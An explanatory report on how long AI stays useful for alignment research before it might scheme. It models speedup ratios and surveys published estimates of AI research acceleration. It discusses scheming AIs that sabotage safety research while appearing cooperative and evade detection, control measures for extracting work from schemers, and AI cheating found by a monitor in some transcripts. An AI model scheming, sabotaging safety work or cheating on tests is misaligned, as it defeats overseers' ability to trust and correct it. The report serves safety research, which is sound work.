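# How long early trustworthy AI stays useful for alignment research if it also speeds up capabilities research

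## What is the early trustworthy window, and why would speed shorten it?

Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to check whether a given system has those aims. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, whatever their aims. The same companies do both, and they now use AI systems for a good part of the work.

Many plans for making very powerful AI safe depend on the early trustworthy window, the period after AI systems become good enough to greatly speed up alignment research and before they start scheming. Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. "Trustworthy" here means only that the systems are not following a concealed plan against the people who check their work. They may still make mistakes, flatter their users and cheat on tests.

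A system that can speed up alignment research can usually speed up capabilities research too, and capabilities research produces the stronger successors that may scheme. So the more useful the AIs in the window are, the sooner the window may close. Planners who count only the speedup to alignment research can therefore expect to have enough time and still run out.

### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

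The usual argument starts from a shortage of labour. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that the people who could do it are few and slow. If large amounts of AI labour go into capabilities research while alignment research still depends on those people, he expects them to run out of time unless someone holds capabilities back.

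Carlsmith therefore aims at an intermediate target: AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A safe superintelligence would meet that description, so the target is no harder to reach than safe superintelligence and may be much easier. With a large, fast workforce of expert-level AIs, people could align a superintelligence at least as well as they could have unaided, and they may succeed where they would otherwise have failed. People can keep supervising throughout, so reaching the target is not yet a handoff, in which AIs do nearly all the work of aligning their successors without waiting for humans to check it.

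This is a fairly convincing argument about feasibility, but it leaves out time. Carlsmith himself lists running out of time, even with such AIs available, as one way the plan could fail.

The idea took this form in 2022, when Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In software, a minimal viable product is the smallest version of a product that already does its job. Leike proposed that researchers build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. He warned that a system with a similar design might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment, although he thought machine-learning research was heading for automation anyway.

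One commenter on the 2022 post wrote that the models would have to be available long enough before danger arrived, or speed up alignment research enough, for progress in that period to at least match all earlier progress. Another guessed that AIs with superhuman skills that were not yet capable of deception would provide useful alignment work for five to ten years or more.

Leike, now at Anthropic, has kept to the plan. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he described the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He wrote that such a model was "in sight", but warned that automated research may speed up capabilities so much that little time remains to work out how to align superintelligence.

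Other developers have similar plans. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in safety work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, justifies this by saying that safety research has to keep up as AI begins to build itself.

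The same report includes a small working example of a weaker AI aligning a stronger one. Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 remedies in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's scores on alignment tests and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The tests cover known and fairly narrow failures, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. In the wider study, a monitoring model also found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The cheating tended to show in the model's written reasoning, so it looks more like ordinary unreliability than scheming.

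### The capability frontier, the safety range and two feedback loops

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) places AI systems on a single scale of capability and marks two points on it for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI the developer could build or deploy safely. To stay safe, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint holds back the frontier, and risk evaluation shows where both are.

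In his next essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith considers the role of AI labour and describes two feedback loops, a framing he thinks he first heard from the researcher Carl Shulman. In the capabilities loop, developers use their AI systems to build more capable ones, which are then better at building their successors. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely work with to extend the safety range. That gives them safe access to more capable systems, which can extend the range further. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI in the safety loop, but he also includes work such as forecasting risks, hardening computer networks and helping rival developers reach agreements.

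The safety loop can protect people in two ways. It can outpace the capabilities loop, so that the safety range always stays ahead of the frontier, or it can restrain the capabilities loop by producing arguments for slowing down and the means to do so. In Carlsmith's bad case, AI labour drives capabilities while human labour remains the bottleneck in alignment. The frontier then quickly moves beyond the safety range, and people lose control of the systems they have built.

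Slowing down has a drawback, which Carlsmith mentions only in a footnote. If developers stop advancing frontier AI, they gain time, but the AI available for safety research also stops improving. A plan that relies on AI labour therefore benefits most from a pause once the available AIs are already very good at alignment research.

Carlsmith calls this a toy model. A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety* objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own range, and that the two are far from independent. Both points are fair, and both matter for the window. A careful company gains little from a long window of its own if a competitor rushes through. Frontier and range are linked because a company can use the AI systems the plan relies on to advance either one.

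### The sweet spot and the window

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage of development when frontier AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but have no realistic way of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He thinks this is the natural time for developers to use whatever restraint they can manage. An earlier pause would give more time to human researchers with weaker tools, while a later one would leave people working alongside systems that could take over.

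He does not think this settles when to slow down. The supply of restraint may not be fixed, because early efforts could build habits and institutions that make later ones easier. He also says that anyone who proposes to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment gives others good reason to doubt that they will slow down.

The early trustworthy window overlaps with the sweet spot, which ends when AIs become able to disempower humanity. The window ends when AIs' motives stop being trustworthy, which can happen before or after that point.

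An AI that schemes but is too weak, or too well guarded, to take over is inside the sweet spot but outside the window. Carlsmith still considers getting alignment research from such systems. Developers would need checks strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage, ways to draw out work the AIs were holding back, and tight limits on what else the AIs could do. He calls this scary and would want it to be temporary, aiming first for enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

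An AI that could disempower humanity but doesn't want to is outside the sweet spot, though it may still be inside the window. Carlsmith calls this territory the "spicy zone", because people there depend on the AIs choosing not to disempower them. He expects that anyone who goes on to build superintelligent agents will eventually have to enter it, and will need to have made real progress on controlling AI motives by then.

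Motives matter so much here because scheming would damage safety research more than capabilities research. An AI seeking power has a reason to spoil work that would expose or correct it, but much less reason to spoil work on making AI more capable. Carlsmith lists this "differential sabotage" among the three basic objections to using AI for safety at all. Once the window closes, the capabilities loop can keep running at full speed while the safety loop yields research that nobody should rely on. Developers may also struggle to notice that the window has closed. They can test a system's capabilities, at least roughly, but a schemer by definition tries to look like a system that is not scheming.

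Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect such a window. First, in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming. If AI that can automate research arrives soon, developers will probably have trained it in much the same way as those models, so it may not scheme either. Second, scheming requires an AI that understands its own situation, makes plans and cares about long-term outcomes, and he thinks much alignment research may not need such an AI. A system can run an experiment or check a result without caring how the field turns out.

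### Width in capability, length in time

The early trustworthy window runs from the point where AI becomes a strong alignment researcher to the point where it starts scheming. Its width is how much better AI has to get between those points, which can be measured in years of progress at the pace researchers would keep without AI help. Its length is the actual calendar time between them.

How long a window of a given width lasts depends on the capabilities speedup, which is how many times faster capabilities research goes with AI help than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that unaided researchers would need two years to cross the window. If AI help doubles their pace, they cross it in one. People then have half as long to use the AIs, even though the window is just as wide and the AIs are no more inclined to scheme at any given level of ability.

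The pace may also change during the window. Each advance makes the AIs better research assistants, so progress will speed up unless research gets harder at least as quickly as they improve. That would leave less time in the later part of the window, when the AIs are most useful for alignment.

If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities research, a short window can allow as much alignment research as a long one, so the ratio of the two speedups matters more than either alone. AI does not speed up some other preparations as much. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, reports Cotra's examples: stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories, and public acceptance of ideas such as a US-China treaty to slow AI down. She would start on these early because they have long lead times.

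Cotra thinks there may be about twelve months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control. That is far shorter than the five to ten years the 2022 commenter had in mind, though the two periods have different end points and neither exactly matches the window. Cotra's period begins when AI can automate AI research, which may be before it is much use for alignment. She warns of this gap, saying a company might have six months of warning and no AI labour fit for safety work. Carlsmith has the same worry, which he calls uneven capability arrival. In that case, the capabilities speedup is already bringing the end of the window closer before anyone has got much alignment research out of it.

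Research that prevents scheming, or delays it to a higher level of capability, widens the window. Slowing capabilities research makes the window last longer but does not change its width.

Carlsmith's worries about the sweet spot also apply to the window, and they suggest three cases. In one, there is no window, because any AI good enough to help much with alignment is already scheming. Some researchers expect this, and if they are right, the speed of progress inside the window doesn't matter. People would need to make the decisive advances in alignment themselves, or refrain from building such systems. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding AI safety organisation, hold a similar view. They favour a long global pause, during which people would find ways to enhance human intelligence and then use that enhanced intelligence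 to work on alignment.

In another case, the window exists but AI development passes through it too fast for anyone to use it. Carlsmith attributes this outcome to the size of the window, the default speed of progress at the frontier, and people's ability to slow down if they try. Here the capabilities speedup causes the failure directly, by leaving too little time to get enough work from AIs that would have done it well and honestly.

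In the remaining case, the window is wide enough, and progress through it slow enough, for AI to finish the alignment research that the next generation of systems requires. Even then, a company has to assign its AIs to that research when they could instead be extending its lead over competitors. Wiblin wrote in February 2026 that no major AI company had made a quantitative commitment about what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect.

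## What ratio of speedups decides whether the window is long enough?

How long the window needs to last depends on how much alignment research people and AIs have to finish inside it. A rough model connects the two. It is this report's own simplification. It starts from the window span (W), which is the window's width in years of unaided progress, and the capabilities speedup (c), and adds two more quantities:

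- Required work (A): the alignment research that people and AIs must finish before the window closes, in years at the pace without AI help.
- Alignment speedup (a): how many times faster alignment research goes with AI help than without it.

Developers moving at c times the unaided pace cross the window in W/c years. Alignment research meanwhile runs at a times its own unaided pace, so the window yields aW/c years of alignment work. A plan without a pause works only if that is at least A, which rearranges to

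a/c ≥ A/W

The left side is the speedup ratio, and the right side is the number of years of alignment progress the plan needs for each year of capability progress.

### A worked example

Nobody knows the value of W or A. If W were 2 and A were 10, for illustration, the plan would need a speedup ratio of 5.

Suppose AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster. The window then lasts 2.4 months, enough for 2 years of alignment work at the unaided pace, which leaves 8 years of work undone. If developers stop advancing capabilities just before the window closes, and their AIs continue alignment research at ten times that pace, the remaining work takes 9.6 months.

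The same arithmetic for other speedups, still with W = 2 and A = 10:

| Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Ratio | Window lasts | Alignment work done | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 months | 2 years | 9.6 months |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 15 days | 2 years | 1.9 months |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 year | 10 years | none |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.4 months | 0.6 years | 3.1 years |

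The first three rows have the same ratio and the same shortfall of 8 years, but the pause shrinks from years to weeks. The ratio determines whether developers need to pause at all. If they do, the pause must last A/a − W/c, which depends heavily on the alignment speedup. So a plan can fall well short of the required ratio and still be workable if AI speeds up alignment research a great deal and the developer can stop for long enough. In the second row, the developer would need a lead of at least 9.6 months, or rivals who agree to stop too.

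Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the nearest published argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They suppose that racing makes AI development twice as fast at every point. Newer systems then replace each generation of AIs twice as quickly, so people have only half as long to use it for safety research. They conclude that racing lowers expected safety progress at every level of capability.

That follows if the extra speed comes from spending more or taking less care, because neither makes an AI of a given level better at alignment research. In the model, c doubles while a stays the same, so the ratio halves. It may not follow if the extra speed comes from AIs that help both fields. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition would also pull human and AI labour out of safety research, which would lower the ratio further.

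### Speedups that change along the way

Speedups will not stay constant while AI improves. To allow for this, let x be how far capability has advanced through the window, from 0 at the start to W at the end. Developers cross a small step dx in dx/c(x) years, and alignment research makes a(x)/c(x) × dx years of progress in that time. Adding up the steps gives the total:

alignment work done = ∫ a(x)/c(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = W

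A factor that multiplies both speedups equally cancels out and leaves the total unchanged, even if it grows from 2 at the start of the window to 200 at the end.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same change of variable in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe depends on the level of technology, and add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over time. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. This result is less reassuring for the window, because less time at each level also means less time to do alignment research there.

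Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result holds only for a "perfectly balanced acceleration". In their example of an unbalanced one, technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite and civilisation has some chance of surviving. If technology speeds up past a certain point and the timetable stays the same, catastrophe becomes certain. The same would apply to alignment research that ran on a fixed timetable.

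Some researchers doubt that the two speedups will rise together. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes forecasts in which most alignment work happens in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It describes these forecasts as assuming that alignment research is held back mainly by a lack of capability, and so becomes more productive as AI becomes more dangerous. If something else holds alignment research back, c can rise through the window while a barely changes.

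Even when the total comes out well, the path can be awkward. Imagine a two-year span in which AI is at first a poor alignment researcher and later an excellent one:

| Part of the window | Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Time taken | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 5 | 2.4 months | 0.4 years |
| Second half | 60 | 20 | 18 days | 3 years |

The total is 3.4 years of work, almost all of it from the last 18 days. Measuring the ratio during the first 2.4 months would give 0.4, but the average across the whole span of capability is 1.7. An early measurement could just as easily be too high.

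### Work that has to be ready early

The total amount of alignment work done in the window also isn't enough to decide whether the window is long enough, because developers need some of that work before the window ends. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, writes that people need enough time "at each stage of AI development" to make sure the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith points out that this remains true when AIs do most or all of the alignment research.

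This replaces the model's single deadline with a series of deadlines. If N(x) is the alignment work that must be finished before capability passes x, the integral from 0 to x must be at least N(x) for every x in the window.

Suppose the plan in the two-part example needs 3 years of work, including 1 year by the halfway point. The total of 3.4 years is enough, but developers reach the halfway point with only 0.4 years done. They would have to pause there for 3.6 months to make up the missing 0.6 years, because the alignment speedup at that point is 2. The same work would take less than four days at the end of the window, when the speedup is 60. A developer under pressure will be tempted to put the work off until then, but that would mean building the more capable AIs without the research meant to make them safe.

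Owen Cotton-Barratt also notes in *Safety tax functions* that some kinds of safety work may be possible only after capabilities reach a certain level. Research on a failure that appears only in stronger models would be one example. Such work has to be done between the capability level at which it becomes possible and the level at which developers need it, so only the speedup ratio between those levels matters, and an earlier surplus of other alignment research doesn't help.

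### Human review and slow experiments

Equal speedups to alignment and capabilities research cancel out only if AI can speed up all of the work. Suppose that human review makes up 10% of the time alignment research takes without AI, and that this review takes just as long with AI. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the research would still take a tenth of its original time, so its speedup could not exceed 10.

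This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing. If a share q of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

With q at 10%, AI that does its part ten times faster gives an overall speedup of about 5.3, and AI that does it a hundred times faster gives 9.2. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents, where the slow share is the human thinking that new problems require, and extra agents don't reduce it. The limit is severe when AI speeds up only a small part of the job. In a calculation about chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), making 20% of the work twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and the maximum is 1.25.

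Capabilities research has slow steps as well, so the ratio depends on which field has more of them. Suppose that 10% of alignment research and 2% of capabilities research stay at human speed, and that AI is exactly as good at the rest of each. With W = 2:

| Speedup of the automated part | Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Ratio | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 1.7 years |
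| 10 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 0.62 | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 0.27 | 0.5 years |
| no limit | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.4 years |

Better AI makes the ratio worse here, although it favours neither field. As AI gets faster, the ratio approaches the slow share of capabilities research divided by the slow share of alignment research, which is 2/10. To reach a ratio of 5 this way, capabilities research would need a slow share five times as large as alignment research's.

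Alignment research may instead speed up less than capabilities research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. It also argues that optimisation tends to leave AIs doing the research with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Dropping human review would be risky even if no AI were scheming, and keeping it takes time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and that automation could speed up AI progress without speeding up the human and institutional processes around it. These arguments don't establish how large the difference would be, and the actual alignment speedup has to be measured.

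The limit of 10 also rests on a strict assumption, that no amount of extra work elsewhere can make up for a shortage of human review. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and lets extra output on one task partly compensate for a shortage on another. If humans do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research capacity can rise to h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its human-only level, where σ measures how easily tasks stand in for each other. When h is 10%, this ceiling is 10 if σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses to calibrate the model.

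Which figure suits alignment depends on what the review is for. If reviewers mostly look for ordinary errors, more experiments and independent replications by AI can replace some of their work. If people need the review to decide whether to trust the AIs' conclusions at all, more output from the same AIs is a poor substitute, and the ceiling would be much nearer 10 than 370.

Experiments that take a fixed time set another limit. If developers need to watch a new training method in use for six months before relying on it, and W = 2, the window lasts long enough only if the capabilities speedup is 4 or less. At a speedup of 10, the window closes after 2.4 months, before the trial is finished, no matter how fast the AIs do everything else. The same is true of a chain of shorter experiments in which each depends on the previous result. Long training runs can slow capabilities research in the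 same way, which would lengthen the window.

### Parallel labour and how companies divide it

AI labour is easy to copy, but a thousand copies don't do a thousand times as much useful research. They duplicate each other's work and try ideas they would have ruled out if they had waited for the others' results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress rises with research output to the power λ, which is between 0 and 1, so doubling output less than doubles the rate of progress.

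Equal increases in research output still cancel out if λ is the same in both fields, but not if alignment research is harder to do in parallel. Suppose λ is 0.4 for alignment and 0.6 for capabilities, and AI multiplies research output in each field by 100. Alignment research then goes 6.3 times faster and capabilities research 15.8 times faster, for a ratio of 0.4. With 10,000 times the output, the ratio drops to 0.16. These exponents are invented, and alignment research might be the easier one to do in parallel. But anyone planning to run enormous numbers of AI alignment researchers still needs a reason to think it is easier, or a way to keep equally many AIs from working on capabilities.

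Companies also choose how to divide the AI labour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that, at full speed, puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, figures it takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because each speedup compares a field with its own pace before AI help, this split doesn't imply a speedup ratio of a tenth. If the human researchers were already split ten to one, dividing AI labour the same way could speed up both fields equally, and the small size of the alignment field would instead make A larger.

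Changing the split does change the ratio. If the lab divided the same 55% of its compute evenly, safety research would get 5.5 times as much as before and capability research 0.55 times as much. If progress is proportional to compute, the ratio would rise tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, the value in the worked example. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the ratio would rise only to about 1.6. A pause is the extreme case, in which safety research continues and capability research gets no compute.

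Shifting resources from capabilities research to alignment research is probably the most direct way for a developer to change the ratio. It raises the alignment speedup, a, and lowers the capabilities speedup, c, without requiring any new discovery. However, the developer falls behind competitors who keep the old split.

### The safety tax and where it peaks

The condition a/c ≥ A/W treats the required alignment work as a single amount, but the need for safety work may rise and fall as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* describes this need as a "safety tax", the investment in safety that a given level of capability requires, relative to the investment in capability. It compares problems that people solve once, such as correcting errors in a noisy signal, with problems that return as the technology develops, such as computer security.

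He expects most dangerous technologies to combine the two. The tax starts low, because a weak technology can do little harm. It rises while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, and later settles at the cost of applying what they have found. The tax will therefore usually have a peak. The height of that peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to invest enough in safety, though a sudden rise is also harder to meet than a gradual one. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but it will have to be very serious if safety at some point needs a thousand times the investment that capabilities get.

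The tax compares total investment up to a given point, while A/W concerns only what developers must add within the window. The ratio they need within the window can be much higher than the tax. Suppose a developer has invested 100 units in capabilities and 10 in safety, and that was enough, so the tax is 10%. If the next 20 units of capability raise the tax to 25%, total safety investment must reach 30. The developer must then add 20 units of safety for 20 of capability, a ratio of one to one. While the tax is rising, the ratio developers need at the margin is always higher than the tax.

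AI differs from technologies such as solar panels because better AI does research, which affects people's ability to pay for safety. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that automating capabilities research sooner than safety research raises the necessary safety tax, and that automating safety research sooner lowers it. The speedup ratio therefore also affects how much money safety requires.

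He expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before that, systems about as good as humans at research and strategy have few ways of causing an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base or a leading AI lab, and a lab looking for hidden activity could make it hard for them to operate from inside. He expects that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, somewhat weaker AIs will have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning smarter systems, so the tax will probably have fallen.

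The two speedups can also differ most in the middle period. Cotton-Barratt argues that before then, people's ability to automate different fields advances at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. Later, a strong superintelligence can probably automate all of them. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields and not in others. He thinks capabilities research is more likely to be ahead than alignment research, because it has better metrics and may require less philosophical judgement about which directions are safe.

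If he is right, developers will need the highest ratio at around the time they are least able to count on it. He says he isn't very confident, and the argument has several weak points. He notes that the claim that fields diverge most in the middle period, taken alone, gives alignment research as good a chance of being ahead as capabilities research. The prediction that capabilities research will lead therefore depends on the points about metrics and judgement.

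The requirement's expected fall after the peak is less certain than its rise, because it depends on the alignment research being done by then. If capabilities research goes much faster than alignment research, AI could become strongly superintelligent with most of the alignment research still to do, and the requirement would be higher than ever.

In a comment on the post, Will Aldred questioned another part of this argument, that AI will become philosophically competent on its way to strong superintelligence. He gave a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers want would by default be competent enough to avoid causing a catastrophe through bad philosophy. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying only on a weaker ability, to reason well about empirical questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a future AI would do something terrible. He thinks developers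 can select for this ability in toy settings where they know the answers and the AI doesn't.

That distinction is reasonable, but developers would have to trust that judgement trained on questions with known answers carries over to the questions that matter, and they couldn't check that directly.

The low tax on early systems could mislead planners too. Cotton-Barratt bases it on the direct harm such systems could do to the world. But during the early trustworthy window, they also do the research that the safety of later systems depends on, and a mistake in that research might do no harm until much later. Developers also have to put some effort into keeping each successor trustworthy, which affects where the window closes.

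### Can one scale of capability be enough?

This arithmetic and Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range both place AI on a single scale, and some readers of *AI for AI safety* objected to that. John, the commenter who complained that the frontier and the range are far from independent, objected more mildly, calling the single scale "obviously an oversimplification, but a reasonable conceit for a toy model". He asked why Carlsmith hadn't described the frontier and the range by, say, their average and their difference. Another commenter wanted a separate axis for alignment, because two AIs can be equally capable while only one of them has bad aims.

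Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. He agreed that the frontier and the range aren't independent, but he finds it natural to picture risk growing with capability and people's ability to make AI safe having to keep up. He said such choices are partly a matter of taste.

John's alternative works quite well for the window. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio a/c corresponds to the difference between the two speeds, and a common acceleration changes their average. The model therefore doesn't require the two speedups to be independent.

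The required ratio rises if alignment research itself advances capabilities, a concern that Carlsmith lists among the practical objections to using AI for safety. If each year of alignment work moves capabilities forward by a tenth of a year, that work uses up part of the window, and with A/W = 5 the required ratio doubles from 5 to 10. If it moves capabilities forward by a fifth of a year, no ratio is high enough. Developers could then finish the work inside the window only by not using its results to build stronger AI.

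The single scale matters most for W, because skill at alignment research and the abilities that make scheming possible, such as long-term planning, may develop in a different order at different companies. A developer whose models became good at designing and checking experiments well before they could pursue long-term plans would have a wide window, while another whose models became equally capable but gained these abilities in a different order could have almost none.

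## How much does AI speed up capabilities research?

Figures published in 2026 for how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic run from below 2 times to more than 45 times. They differ so much mainly because they count different things:

- Code written: how many times more code each person produces.
- Researcher productivity: how many times faster a researcher finishes a given task.
- Research labour: how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it.
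- Overall capability progress: how many times faster the company's models improve. The part of this speedup that AI causes is c.

The definition of research labour comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He calls it "serial labor acceleration", and it covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. A researcher may finish today's tasks four times faster with AI without getting four times as much valuable work done, because some of those tasks wouldn't have been worth doing without it. Having every employee work four times faster is also worth much more than having four times as many employees, because they would get in each other's way.

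### How eight times the code becomes 1.5 times the progress

Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula in which research output grows by the increase in code written, raised to the power of coding's share of working time. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI lets them write eight times as much code but helps with nothing else, they get 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done. Kwa, a METR researcher, is giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

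They also need computing power to test their ideas. If the company's chips are already busy, researchers who write eight experiments in the time they used to spend on one will have to leave most of them in a queue. Greenblatt suggests a rough formula for this:

AI research progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With no extra computing power, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the research progress. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of capability progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times the old pace.

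| Quantity | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Code written | 8 |
| Research labour | 2.8 |
| AI research progress | 1.8 |
| Overall capability progress | 1.5 |

The speedup depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody knows well. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same eightfold increase in code would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, and 1.7 times as fast with 0.7.

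### Code per engineer and the share of work Claude leads

The eightfold figure for code output comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, and compares the second quarter of that year with the average for 2021 to 2024. Kwa's estimate of 2.8 times the research output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other research work. If it can't, researchers will move their time to other tasks, so producing eight times the code requires AI to have made coding much faster, by a factor of 23 in one of his cases. If it can, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of about 4 times is enough. Research output comes to between 2.75 and 3.07 times the old level in these two cases.

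The estimate is more vulnerable to changes in the code itself. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task, and if Anthropic's code has grown by the same factor, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers also now write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. But the calculation also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which is surely too pessimistic. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5.

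*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports a much larger number from Anthropic's October securities filing, which says each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The same formulas would give 6.7 times the research labour and 2.2 times the overall progress. But the formulas count every line equally, and if output per engineer really went from 8 times to 45 times the old level in about three months, much of the added code is probably of little value. The number is therefore a poor basis for estimating c.

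Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research AI does. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regularly publishing figures on AI's part in research, human oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

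*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none had reached the top step, where AI works with no human involvement.

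The 26% can't be converted directly into a speedup. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times faster. The actual speedup is presumably larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead. But it could be smaller if Claude leads the easy tasks while people remain the bottleneck on the hard ones. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence, though Claude did the rating. It suggests that c was rising quickly but doesn't show how high it was.

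### Trials and surveys of research speed

The obvious way to measure how AI affects researchers' productivity is to randomly assign whether they can use it on each task. METR ran this experiment with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. The slowdown is out of date as a measure of what AI does now, but the study is still a good reason to doubt people's reports about their own speed.

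METR had difficulty repeating the trial because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. One developer, quoted by METR in February 2026, compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers also kept some tasks out of the study. The tasks people refuse to do without AI are probably those where AI helps most, so a trial that leaves them out will tend to understate how much AI speeds up work.

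Researchers can also estimate the speedup without asking anyone to give up AI. METR took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. People had chosen which tasks to give to the AI, so these figures overstate the gain on research as a whole.

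In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* compared two AI models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work with one of the models to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. That is a large gain for a change of model, but it comes from a small pilot on one well-defined task, and the trial didn't measure how much either model improves on having no AI. The speedup figure also leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for chips, which keeps research progress from speeding up as much as the researchers do.

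Surveys give higher numbers. The median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey reported producing four times as much with AI. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't said what the question was or how long people had spent answering it, and guessed that the true gain in research labour was about 1.55 times. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. In its own 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work, because people can do much more work without it being worth much more to their team.

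### METR's assessment of Anthropic

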